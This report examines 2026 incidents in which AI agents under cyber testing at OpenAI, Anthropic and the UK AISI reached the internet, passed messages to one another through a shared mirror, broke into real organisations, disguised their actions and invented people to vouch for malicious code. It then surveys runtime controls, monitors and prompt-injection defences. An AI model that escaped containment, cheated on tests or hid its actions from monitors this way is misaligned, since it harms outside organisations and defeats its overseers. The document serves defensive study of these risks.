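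The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test. They used the mirror to leave each other messages and exploited previously unknown flaws in its software to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the figures are approximate, and some communication was missing from their data.

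OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the mirror in the same way, but the on-call responders said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the mirror offline, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the mirror and blocked the flaws they had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

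Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security alerts and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the activity ran from 9 to 13 July and ended after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, so the attack may already have been fading.

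Segmentation inside Hugging Face did not contain the agents for long. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control in several clusters in under 13 hours, mostly on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems set off an alert. The agents took control of more of the research cluster in the roughly five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were investigating the same incident.

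Stopping everything took longer still. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July it shut down another version it had since found. OpenAI owned the models and ran the test environment, so one company governed the network, but it still took ten days from the alert to find the last part of it.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations.

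Claude was meant to stay inside a closed network that Irregular, a company that builds such tests, ran for Anthropic. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other and the network was connected to the internet, so Claude didn't have to break through anything to reach it. The models had their usual safety training but, as at OpenAI, ran without the classifiers that protect the public versions.

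Four of the six runs attacked the same company, whose web address happened to match the name of a fictional target. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it about an hour later. In the sixth, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The older Opus 4.7 continued after reaching the same conclusion. Mythos 5 considered early in its run that it might be affecting real systems, but convinced itself that it was not.

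The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but nobody had noticed any of them before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. The company halted all its cyber tests that day and identified the three incidents the next. Two of the affected organisations learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, which was still trying to reach the third when it published. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The complaint seems fair, because Anthropic began the review only after another company's failure became public.

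Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to give a model the goals its developer intends. But it later wrote in an assessment that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It now tests how models behave in a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company has moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and is introducing new rules for outside testers.

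### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff wanted to see what models could do with the resources a human attacker would have, so they also had the developers' classifiers switched off. The boundary they cared about was a set of virtual machines that separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it.

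The harm went through the open connection instead. AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, and it invented people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

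AISI's security team caught this on 28 July through general monitoring of outgoing traffic, three days after it began. The alert was triggered by data leaving through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff reviewed the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

AISI admits that in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise legitimately. But agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed. AISI knows of no real-world harm, though it says that in several cases human vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented it.

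### Slow to notice, quicker to stop

| Who ran the test | Earliest known outside activity | What alerted staff | Time before they noticed | Response once they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July, after the mirror's repair | Alert about attacks on its own systems | 11 days | Began stopping runs after about 5½ hours |
| Anthropic | April | Review of old transcripts | About three months | Stopped all cyber tests the same day |
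| AISI | 25 July | Alert about outgoing traffic | About three days | Ended all runs within an hour |

Each organisation took far longer to notice the breach than to act on it. The OpenAI row makes the company look better than it should, because it leaves out the internet access in May and June that some staff had seen. AISI noticed soonest, and it was the only one of the three whose alert came from traffic leaving the test environment. It also knew its connection was open. Anthropic thought its environment was sealed, which may be why nobody was checking outgoing traffic.

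A firm could gain a lot from fairly simple alarms on the perimeter. If an environment should have no internet access, a single successful outside connection justifies waking someone up. Nobody has to judge the agent's behaviour, which avoids most of the difficulty of deciding what counts as abnormal.

### Configuration errors or growing capability

These incidents can be read as mistakes in unusual tests. The developers had asked the models to attack computers, removed the classifiers and in many cases set tasks that had no solution. Anthropic left its connection open by accident and AISI did so by choice, so neither case shows an agent defeating a well-built perimeter. Even at OpenAI, much of the trouble came from ordinary lapses, such as a shared login and a decision to let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could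 fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and harness of its public products.

OpenAI's figure is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own preliminary experiments. It is also a rate, so if the public products run a hundred times as many agents as the tests did, a hundredfold reduction would leave about the same number of incidents. The actual number should be much lower, since few customers ask an agent to hack anything, but nobody has published enough data to estimate it.

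The alternative reading is that perimeters fail as agents become more capable. The best evidence is OpenAI's July repair. Staff fixed the flaws that the agents had used and resumed testing, but within a day agents had reached the internet again by another route. More careful configuration would have helped, but no administrator can block an unknown flaw. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. One of the independent investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

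Growing capability explains much less about Anthropic's incidents. Claude mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, and only the newest of the three models stopped on its own when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend. They do show that a model's ability to break out is distinct from its willingness to do so, and that developers may be able to reduce willingness even as ability keeps rising.

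The two readings are more compatible than they first appear. Large networks always contain mistakes, and most are harmless because nobody finds them. A thousand persistent agents that share what they learn will find more of them, so the same standard of administration gives less protection than it used to. Similarly, AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. I think configuration errors account for most of what happened in 2026, but a firm that expects to solve the problem by being more careful probably underestimates how careful it will have to be.

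OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. It is also isolating or replacing the services that sandboxes share, and building tools to halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once. The layers should help if an agent has to defeat each one separately, but if both sets of network controls depend on the same administrator account, an agent that obtains the account defeats both.

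### What an ordinary firm can infer

Most firms don't ask their agents to attack computers, and they use commercial models with the safeguards switched on. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. So the incidents provide almost no evidence of how often an ordinary purchasing or customer-service agent will break out of its environment. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, although the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI's report followed a few days later, but it also concerned a cyber test.

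The incidents are better evidence about how well perimeters hold than about how agents behave. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their environment was sealed, and a short test from inside it would have shown that it wasn't. The manufacturer can run the same test by trying to reach an unlisted website from the search agent's machine, and should repeat it after every change to the network. It should also check what its agents share, because two agents on separate machines are not isolated from each other if both can write to the same software mirror or calendar.

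Logs need similar protection. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its graders and monitors read. Whichever account is more complete, a firm is safer if it records traffic at the gateway, where the agent can't edit anything.

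Ordinary deployments are most like AISI's tests, because a firm that lets its agents use email and public websites has opened the connection on purpose. Its sandbox could work perfectly while an agent sends something harmful through a permitted channel. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes between access that a misconfiguration left open and access that the testers had granted, but the difference hardly matters to the people on the other end of the connection.

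Many firms will be exposed to agents run by other companies. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not detected the intrusion, although Claude had used well-known techniques. A manufacturer with no agents still has reason to replace weak passwords and watch for unusual activity, because it can't rely on other companies' perimeters to contain their agents.

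## The case for rules on each action

The manufacturer's firewall can't stop the negotiating agent from emailing the firm's highest acceptable price to the supplier, because the agent needs email to bargain. People who favour rules on each action want software to check that message before it leaves and block it if it breaks a rule. The agent could then continue with the purchase. A shutdown would halt the whole purchase, and a stricter firewall would cut off the agent's email altogether.

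A firm can also read, test and change a rule. If a rule lets the payments agent pay only approved suppliers, and only up to $10,000, an auditor can apply it by hand to any payment the software refused and get the same answer.

### What makes a check binding

The agent proposes an action, usually as a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments, such as a payee and an amount. Separate software at the enforcement point checks the proposal against the rules and runs the action if they allow it. Otherwise it refuses and usually tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls because an amount sits in a known field there, while a model's reasoning is free text.

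A rule check binds an agent only if every action has to pass through it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, contrast this with voluntary compliance, in which the agent consults the rules itself and could skip that step. A firm that rents an agent from a vendor that supplies only logs can't intercept the agent's actions and will learn of a violation only afterwards.

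Agents that run code are especially hard to check, because a check on tool calls may detect a request to run a script but miss a deletion inside it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the check in the operating system, which handles every file the script opens and every connection it makes. This system still misses changes inside other services, such as an edit to a database, so those services need their own checks.

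The agent must also be unable to alter the check. Many agents screen their own output, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write code could, in principle, write code that avoids the screening. The enforcement software also needs protection from outsiders, since whoever controls it can approve any action.

A decision to allow an action also has to be valid when the action takes effect. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who lowered a limit during a negotiation and whose agent then exceeded the new limit. A second check just before the deal would have prevented this.

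A firm that meets these conditions gains another way to stop its agents. The finance manager could change the rules to refuse every action, and the change would apply to all agents at once. The agents would keep running and making proposals, but none of their proposals would take effect. A crash of the enforcement software has the same effect if the firm has set the software to refuse actions whenever it can't reach a decision. Kaptein and colleagues consider this default the only acceptable one where regulators require guarantees. The default also means that a fault in one program can halt all of the firm's purchasing.

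### A policy as a mathematical function

Kaptein and colleagues give a general account of what such a rule can depend on. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. Two of its three authors work with Kyvvu, a company whose enforcement product it describes.

They define an agent's path as the list of steps it has taken on a task. Each step has a type (calling the model, using a tool or delegating to another agent), an input and an output. A policy is then a function:

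π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, including its registered purpose and owner. P is its path so far, and s is its proposed next step. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read restricted data. The result is the probability that taking the step would violate the policy. The same inputs must always produce the same result, or nobody could reproduce a decision later.

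When several policies apply, the enforcement software combines their results:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If two policies return 0.3 and 0.4, for example, the combined score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. The organisation chooses the scores at which the software lets a step proceed, pauses it for a person to review, or blocks it.

The formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, and violations of related rules seldom are. It also lets minor concerns accumulate. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a score of 0.65, which might block a step that no single policy would have blocked. Kyvvu's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, because the company doesn't yet have the data to turn them into probabilities. Most practical rules return only 0 or 1, so these problems affect a minority of rules.

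An instruction in a prompt is not a policy in this sense. The instruction "Never email confidential data" makes the model less likely to propose such an email, but nothing evaluates the email if the model does propose it. If the instruction reduces leaks from one task in 20 to one in 1,000, a firm that runs 10,000 tasks should still expect about ten.

Ordinary access control is a very simple policy. It returns 0 if the type of step is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it isn't. It uses only the agent's identity and the type of step, not the path, the details of the step or the shared record.

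### A confidential file and an email

Suppose the negotiating agent is allowed to read a confidential file that contains the manufacturer's highest acceptable price, and is also allowed to email people outside the firm. The manufacturer doesn't want it to email outsiders after reading the file.

| Step the agent proposes | Static permissions | Path rule | Has the agent read the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
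| 1. Email the supplier to ask about delivery dates | Allow | Allow | No |
| 2. Read the price file | Allow | Allow | Yes, from now on |
| 3. Email the finance manager | Allow | Allow, because she works for the firm | Yes |
| 4. Email the supplier an offer | Allow | Block | Yes |

Static permissions can't produce the right answers here. In steps 1 and 4 the same agent proposes the same type of action, so a check based only on the agent and the type of action must treat them identically. If the manufacturer withdraws the permission to email outsiders, the agent can't ask about delivery dates. If it withdraws access to the file, the agent won't know how much it may pay.

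The path rule gives different answers because the path has changed. The software can apply the rule without rereading the agent's whole history by keeping a single yes-or-no entry, which changes at step 2, and checking it whenever the agent tries to email an outsider. If the negotiating agent has a sub-agent read the file, the entry has to pass back to the negotiating agent along with the price. Kaptein and colleagues leave open how much of a sub-agent's record should carry over.

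The rule is crude, however. Once the agent knows its price limit, it can't send the supplier anything, even an offer well below the limit or a thank-you note. The manufacturer could have a person approve each email after step 2, or it could track whether the email contains anything from the file.

### From single actions to tracked data

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules with three main parts. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, the check is a list of conditions, and the enforcement is what happens if they hold. In the paper's example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. It can also stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model reconsider. A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, so the manufacturer would need one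 rule for payments to unapproved suppliers and another for payments above $10,000.

Progent keeps a list of the tool calls that an agent may make for its current task and blocks all other calls. A language model writes the list from the user's request and proposes changes as the work proceeds. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

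1. At first, the agent may only search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes to let the agent read mail and post messages. This widens the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to allow messages to that name only. This narrows the permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
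4. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model is fooled and proposes to let the agent send email, that is another widening, which the approver can refuse.

A solver, rather than the language model, classifies the model's proposals. This program tests whether logical conditions can all be true together, and here it looks for any tool call that the new list would allow and the old one would not. If it finds none, the change is a narrowing. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink until someone approves an increase. In the price example, this would help only if, after step 2, the model proposed removing the supplier from the permitted recipients.

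CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tracks data instead. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains how CaMeL works. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A separate model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it can't call tools or change the plan. As the program runs, the software attaches two labels to every value, one for where it came from and one for who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the rules.

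In the price example, CaMeL could allow the thank-you note, because nothing in it came from the file, and block an email that quotes the highest acceptable price. An offer is harder to judge because, if the agent calculates it from that price, it inherits the file's restriction, and the manufacturer has to explicitly allow offers to leave the firm. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the same design to agent networks, where an orchestrator and a database agent can both receive malicious text through their tools. Both treat that text as data, so it can't change what they do next.

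FIDES (Costa and colleagues, 2025) also labels data while the agent works. Confidentiality labels restrict where information may go, and integrity labels record whether its source can be trusted. As Shi and colleagues note, someone has to label the sources in advance. If nobody marks the price file as confidential, the software has no basis for protecting it.

Neither approach deals with changes in circumstances between the decision and the action. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, address this with permissions that each cover a single action. Their software takes a fully specified action, such as a payment of $9,500 to a named supplier, and checks it against the organisation's root policy and a day-to-day policy that can add restrictions but can't remove any. It also requires valid evidence for every condition, such as an unexpired approval, before it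 can issue a grant for exactly that payment. When the payments agent uses the grant, the software checks the conditions again and marks the grant as used. If the amount or the rules change, the payment needs a new decision.

Wu and colleagues, who all work at the security company Chengdu Havenlon, tested a small version for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant produced exactly one payment. They say this shows that the design can run, but not that it is ready for real use. They also leave it to the firm to ensure that no payment can happen without a grant.

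### Who writes the rules

Kaptein and colleagues would have compliance staff fill in templates, for example by choosing which actions need approval and how sensitive data must be before the software stops an agent from sending it outside. They recommend starting each new rule in a trial mode, in which the software records the actions it would have blocked but lets them through.

Templates work well for general rules, but much of what people want from an agent depends on the job. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give their coding agents. They extracted 2,116 statements, of which 64% were rules about behaviour. Among the rules that software could check by observing the agent's actions, only 26% included every command and file the check would need. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" leaves out the command that runs the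 tests.

One proposal is to have an agent write the detailed rules, since it has already read the project. The firm loads its own rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add to them but can't weaken them. Progent also lets an organisation set fixed rules that override whatever the model drafts.

Models make mistakes when they draft rules, and enforcement software applies a bad rule as consistently as a good one. Wang and colleagues had o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, write rules for robots that do household tasks. Almost 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite mistake. When a model turned an instruction restricting bulk calendar changes into a rule, it left out the word "bulk", so the rule flagged an agent for moving one appointment.

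Feedback helped when Zheng and colleagues showed a model the violations its rules had missed and let it revise the rules once. The revised rules caught 26 of the 28. But the model had just seen these cases, so the result doesn't show how well the revised rules would do on new ones.

### Attacks stopped and violations missed

Most published tests of these systems concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In AgentDojo, a common benchmark from 2024, agents handle banking, travel, messages and office files while an attacker tries to divert them. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without it. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

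Those tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the unprotected figures are now mainly of historical interest. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, fell for only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks without the rules and 0.5% with them. The rules had fewer successful attacks to prevent with the newer model, but they still prevented most of them.

The 1.0% figure reflects the quality of the rules that the model drafted. It is not evidence for Progent's guarantee that permissions can't widen without approval, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the software approve every widening automatically. Even without updates, the initial list reduced attack success to 2.5%. When the researchers simulated a careful user who reviewed every widening, no attack succeeded.

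Accounts of CaMeL agree about its security but differ about its drawbacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks while agents complete a comparable share of their tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the drop in completed tasks comparatively modest. Shi and colleagues, whose system competes with CaMeL, object that it makes agents less useful and requires developers to rebuild them.

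Violations that develop over several steps are much harder to catch. Li and colleagues tested their own system, VIGIL, which judges each action against everything the agent has done so far. They compared it with AgentSpec, Progent and a language model that read the whole record and gave a verdict. The main test used 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule.

| System | Violations caught, out of 72 | Legitimate runs wrongly flagged, out of 80 | Share of violations caught on AgentDojo |
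|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 99.3% |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 | 99.0% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 95.0% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 96.7% |

All four do well on AgentDojo, where a single action usually reveals the violation. On the main test, AgentSpec and Progent miss around half the violations, as the price example would lead us to expect, because they mostly judge one action at a time. Li and colleagues designed this test around the kind of violation that VIGIL can detect, so it probably makes their system look better than it is. Even so, the results suggest that a firm worried about sequences of actions shouldn't rely on AgentDojo scores.

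How well a rule works also depends on where it is checked. Zheng and colleagues ran 190 coding tasks, 114 of which involved a violation, sometimes inside a script. Their operating-system check detected 77% of the violations, while three systems that check tool calls, including FIDES, each detected between 34% and 40%. FIDES can't inspect what happens inside scripts, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it tracks data elsewhere. The result held when the researchers repeated the test with a different 2026 model.

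### Lost work and delay

Most of VIGIL's alarms could be false at a firm whose agents rarely break rules. In the table, it wrongly flagged 8 of 80 legitimate runs, but almost half of the runs in that test were violations. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 tasks a day and ten of them break a rule. At the same error rates, VIGIL would catch nine or ten of those and wrongly interrupt about 99 legitimate tasks, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. In a separate study of 216 runs with published agent tools, about one run in six broke a rule, and 34 of VIGIL's 44 alarms were correct. A firm whose agents break rules less often than that would see a larger share of false alarms.

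An agent can still complete a task after a refusal if it finds another way to do it, and whether it does depends heavily on the refusal message. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, agents went on to comply after 98% of detected violations when the message included the broken rule and how to follow it, but after only 31% when the software simply refused. The full system also interfered wrongly with 18 of 76 runs that had followed the rules, mostly because a model had drafted the rules too broadly.

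Checking adds little delay. Wang and colleagues found that AgentSpec's checks took milliseconds. Zheng and colleagues' system made an agent's work take 1.9% longer, and software builds with nothing else running took up to 8.4% longer. VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run, but a model spent about four of those seconds drafting rules that a firm could store and reuse. Approval by a person is far slower. If the payments agent needs the finance manager's consent at midnight, the motors may have to wait until morning.

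### Incomplete rules

Defenders of action rules argue that nobody has to list every harmful action in advance, which would be impossible, because the software can block whatever the rules don't expressly allow. An oversight in the rules then blocks some legitimate work, which somebody will notice and complain about, instead of letting harm through.

This reply is good, but blocking by default can also stop harmless actions. All 47 of Progent's false alarms in Li and colleagues' test were harmless actions missing from its list of allowed actions. A firm could reasonably block by default for payments, where there are few legitimate actions and mistakes are costly, and use a looser rule for web searches.

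Blocking by default also does not help when a permitted action needs a limit. Li and colleagues found a set of instructions from NVIDIA, the chip company, for agents submitting jobs to a shared computing cluster. The instructions set no limit on retries, so an agent could resubmit a failing job indefinitely, using expensive processors each time.

### Permitted actions used for bad ends

An agent can follow every rule and still do what an attacker wants. Suppose someone writes a marketplace listing that persuades the search agent to prefer inferior motors. Recommending motors is the agent's job, so its tool calls would pass a check. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't prevent this kind of manipulation, and they left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests. They argue that an attacker who controls the information could mislead a human buyer too.

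Defenders can reply that the rules still limit the loss, since the firm will pay only approved suppliers and no more than $10,000 at a time. The payments agent could make three payments of $9,000, but a path rule that adds up earlier payments would stop the second. A limit that several agents share is harder to enforce, because the software has to add up all their spending.

An agent that knows the rules and plans around them is more worrying. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that current agents don't do this, but they called the assumption fragile. It has looked weaker since July, when OpenAI's agents looked for ways to cheat on a test and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Those agents were working under unusual conditions, and a purchasing agent may never behave like them, but a firm takes a risk if it writes its rules assuming that the agent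 won't. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the software could simulate an agent's next several steps before allowing the current one. They acknowledge that this might require a model to predict those steps, which would make the software's decisions less predictable.

### Users who widen permissions

People tend to approve whatever lets them finish their work. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the changes to Progent's rules widened them and needed approval. At that rate, if each task involved 20 changes, an employee who supervises 200 tasks a day would still receive about 240 requests, and would probably stop reading them carefully. Kaptein and colleagues say more generally that a human reviewer who faces too much material under time pressure may become a rubber stamp.

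The best reply is to set the most important limits where users can't change them. If only the manufacturer's finance department can change the $10,000 limit, the software will refuse a larger payment even if an impatient buyer approves every request. A firm can also have the software automatically reject every request to widen an agent's permissions. In Shi and colleagues' tests, this was the most secure option that didn't involve a person, but it prevents an agent from finishing any task that turns out to need more than its initial permissions.

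Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the rule-writing model, again with every widening approved, and these raised attack success only slightly. But they simulated all their users, both careless and careful, so their results can't show how often a real employee would approve a harmful request. A firm could get some idea from its own records by checking how many requests each person refuses and how long they spend on each. It could also slip in an occasional request that nobody should approve.

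## The case for watching behaviour and restricting it by degrees

Supporters of behaviour-based control worry about actions that no rule covers because nobody foresaw them. A rule that caps payments at $10,000, for example, exists because someone at the manufacturer foresaw an overpayment. Supporters want restrictions that tighten in proportion to how far, and how dangerously, an agent departs from what it should be doing.

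A firm can block everything its rules don't allow only if someone can list the actions an agent needs. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a general-purpose agent, such as a digital office worker, because its possible activities are open-ended by design. Risk assessors who must approve each activity in advance often refuse to approve such an agent for real use, or insist on restrictions so tight that it can do only routine tasks. One alternative is to treat the agent like an apprentice and collect evidence of its fitness over time. The comparison is imperfect, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable for its actions.

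Supporters also want a response between doing nothing and stopping everything. A fixed rule is predictable because it gives the same answer to the same request, but that answer is usually just yes or no. If the negotiating agent sends twice as many emails as usual, it may have malfunctioned, or the supplier may be asking a lot of questions. Slowing the agent down for an hour does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

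### From a record to a response

The software records each action, including the tool, inputs, time and result, and compares the record with the behaviour expected of the agent. That expectation can come from the task, since an agent searching for motors has no reason to open the payroll file. It can also come from a written specification of how to use a tool, which might require checking the supplier's certificate before any order, or from a statistical baseline of the agent's normal behaviour, drawn from past runs.

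Next, the software scores the departure. A simple score for a baseline is:

score = (observed value − usual average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the value normally varies. If the negotiating agent usually sends five emails an hour, with a standard deviation of two, then sending nine in an hour gives a score of 2 and sending 500 gives a score of almost 250. The firm decides how to respond to different scores. A new agent has no past runs, so at first its firm has to rely on the task and the specification.

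| Response | What happens in the motor purchase | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The negotiating agent may send only five emails an hour | Bargaining takes longer |
| Require approval | The finance manager reads each email before it leaves | Staff time, and perhaps a wait until morning |
| Remove one tool | The agent loses email but can still read offers | Bargaining stops until someone restores email |
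| Pause | The harness holds the agent at its current step and keeps its memory | An offer may expire |
| Isolate | The agent works on without outside connections | Nobody receives its work until staff reconnect it |
| Roll back | Staff restore files and settings to an earlier saved state | Good work done since then disappears |
| Terminate | The harness ends the agent | Someone has to start the task again |

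A firm doesn't have to try these restrictions in order. An attempt to pay an unknown account could justify an immediate pause, even if the agent's record was perfect until then. The firm also has to apply each restriction across the network, because removing email from the negotiating agent achieves little if that agent can still send messages through the search agent.

The security company Check Point proposes another response, called agentic steering. According to the Finnish technology news site ETN, software compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers the agent a safe alternative. Check Point would still stop a hijacked agent automatically. It recommends steering for a problem it considers much more common: an agent that pursues its task so single-mindedly that it deletes files or uses a forbidden tool to get past an obstacle.

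In Check Point's own experiments, offering agents an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and the agents finished almost as many tasks as they did without security controls. However, Check Point sells security products, and ETN gives no figures for these results. Zheng and colleagues found that coding agents comply more often when a refusal explains the rule, which offers some independent support.

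### How VIGIL finds a missing step

VIGIL, from Li and colleagues, derives expected behaviour from written specifications and needs no data from past runs. It checks the whole run but, like a fixed rule, returns only a yes or a no.

In Li and colleagues' main example, an agent processes dashcam video for a self-driving car and marks moving objects so that the car can avoid them. The camera moves with the car, so the agent first estimates the camera's motion and corrects for it. The specification requires the agent to validate intermediate results like this estimate before using them. The agent instead checked only the format of its final output, which passed. Every tool call looked harmless, but a bad motion estimate could have made a pedestrian look like part of the background.

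VIGIL would handle the run as follows.

1. It turns each tool call into an event that lists the action, its named inputs, whether it succeeded and part of the output. It keeps the events in order.
2. A language model translates the specification into formal statements, using only actions, input names and values from the run. Conventional software rejects any statement that it can't match to the run.
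3. A solver tests whether the recorded events contradict each statement.
4. If they do, the solver identifies the event at fault, and VIGIL blocks it if it hasn't happened yet.

The statement that the dashcam agent violated is roughly:

uses(e, x) ⇒ there is an earlier event e′ such that validates(e′, x)

In words, whenever an event uses a result x, an earlier event must have validated x. Both events must involve the same x, so validating a different result doesn't count. Other kinds of rule can ban an action outright, require a second action to follow it, or forbid an action until a condition is met.

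VIGIL can block a forbidden action, or one that lacks a required earlier step, before it takes effect. If the specification requires something to happen later, such as a confirmation after an order, VIGIL cannot check this until the run ends. After VIGIL blocks an action, the firm's own system can halt the run, ask a person, or return the agent's sandbox to its last saved state and let the agent plan again.

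VIGIL's success in its main test depended on detailed records. When Li and colleagues removed the inputs, so that the records showed which tools the agent used but not on which files, the share of violations VIGIL caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%. Even the higher figure comes from fairly clear cases, because the researchers excluded runs in which they couldn't identify both the broken obligation and the events responsible.

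VIGIL can reliably conclude that a validation never happened only if its record is complete, and scripts leave gaps in that record. VIGIL missed a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required integrity check in between, because the record showed only that the agent had run the script.

In tests on published agent tools, VIGIL flagged several cases where an agent ignored a plain instruction. The software company Databricks told agents to stop immediately if a program they needed was missing or outdated, but one agent carried on after its version check failed to confirm that the program was recent enough. Li and colleagues replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only logged commands, so VIGIL never interrupted live work. Their results therefore provide evidence about detection, but little about how well an agent recovers after a halt or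 a rollback.

### Interrupting a robot

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studied both detection and recovery, using a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. Governance software sits between the agent and the robot, and every command has to pass through it. Before an action, the software can allow it, refuse it, refer it to a person, or modify it, for instance by slowing the arm. During the action, a watcher monitors things like force, speed, repeated attempts and the presence of people. If something goes wrong, the software can let the robot continue, pause it, stop it, return it to an earlier safe state, or hand control to a person.

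Suppose the robot is fetching an object from a room that people also use. The layer allows the grasp but limits its force. When someone walks close to the arm, the layer pauses it and alerts a supervisor, then lets it resume once the person moves away. If the grip becomes unstable, the layer starts a repositioning routine. Cutting the power when the person approached might have made the robot drop the object.

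The researchers ran 1,000 simulated trials of each system. The two-stage check is their own reconstruction of an existing robot safety system called RoboGuard.

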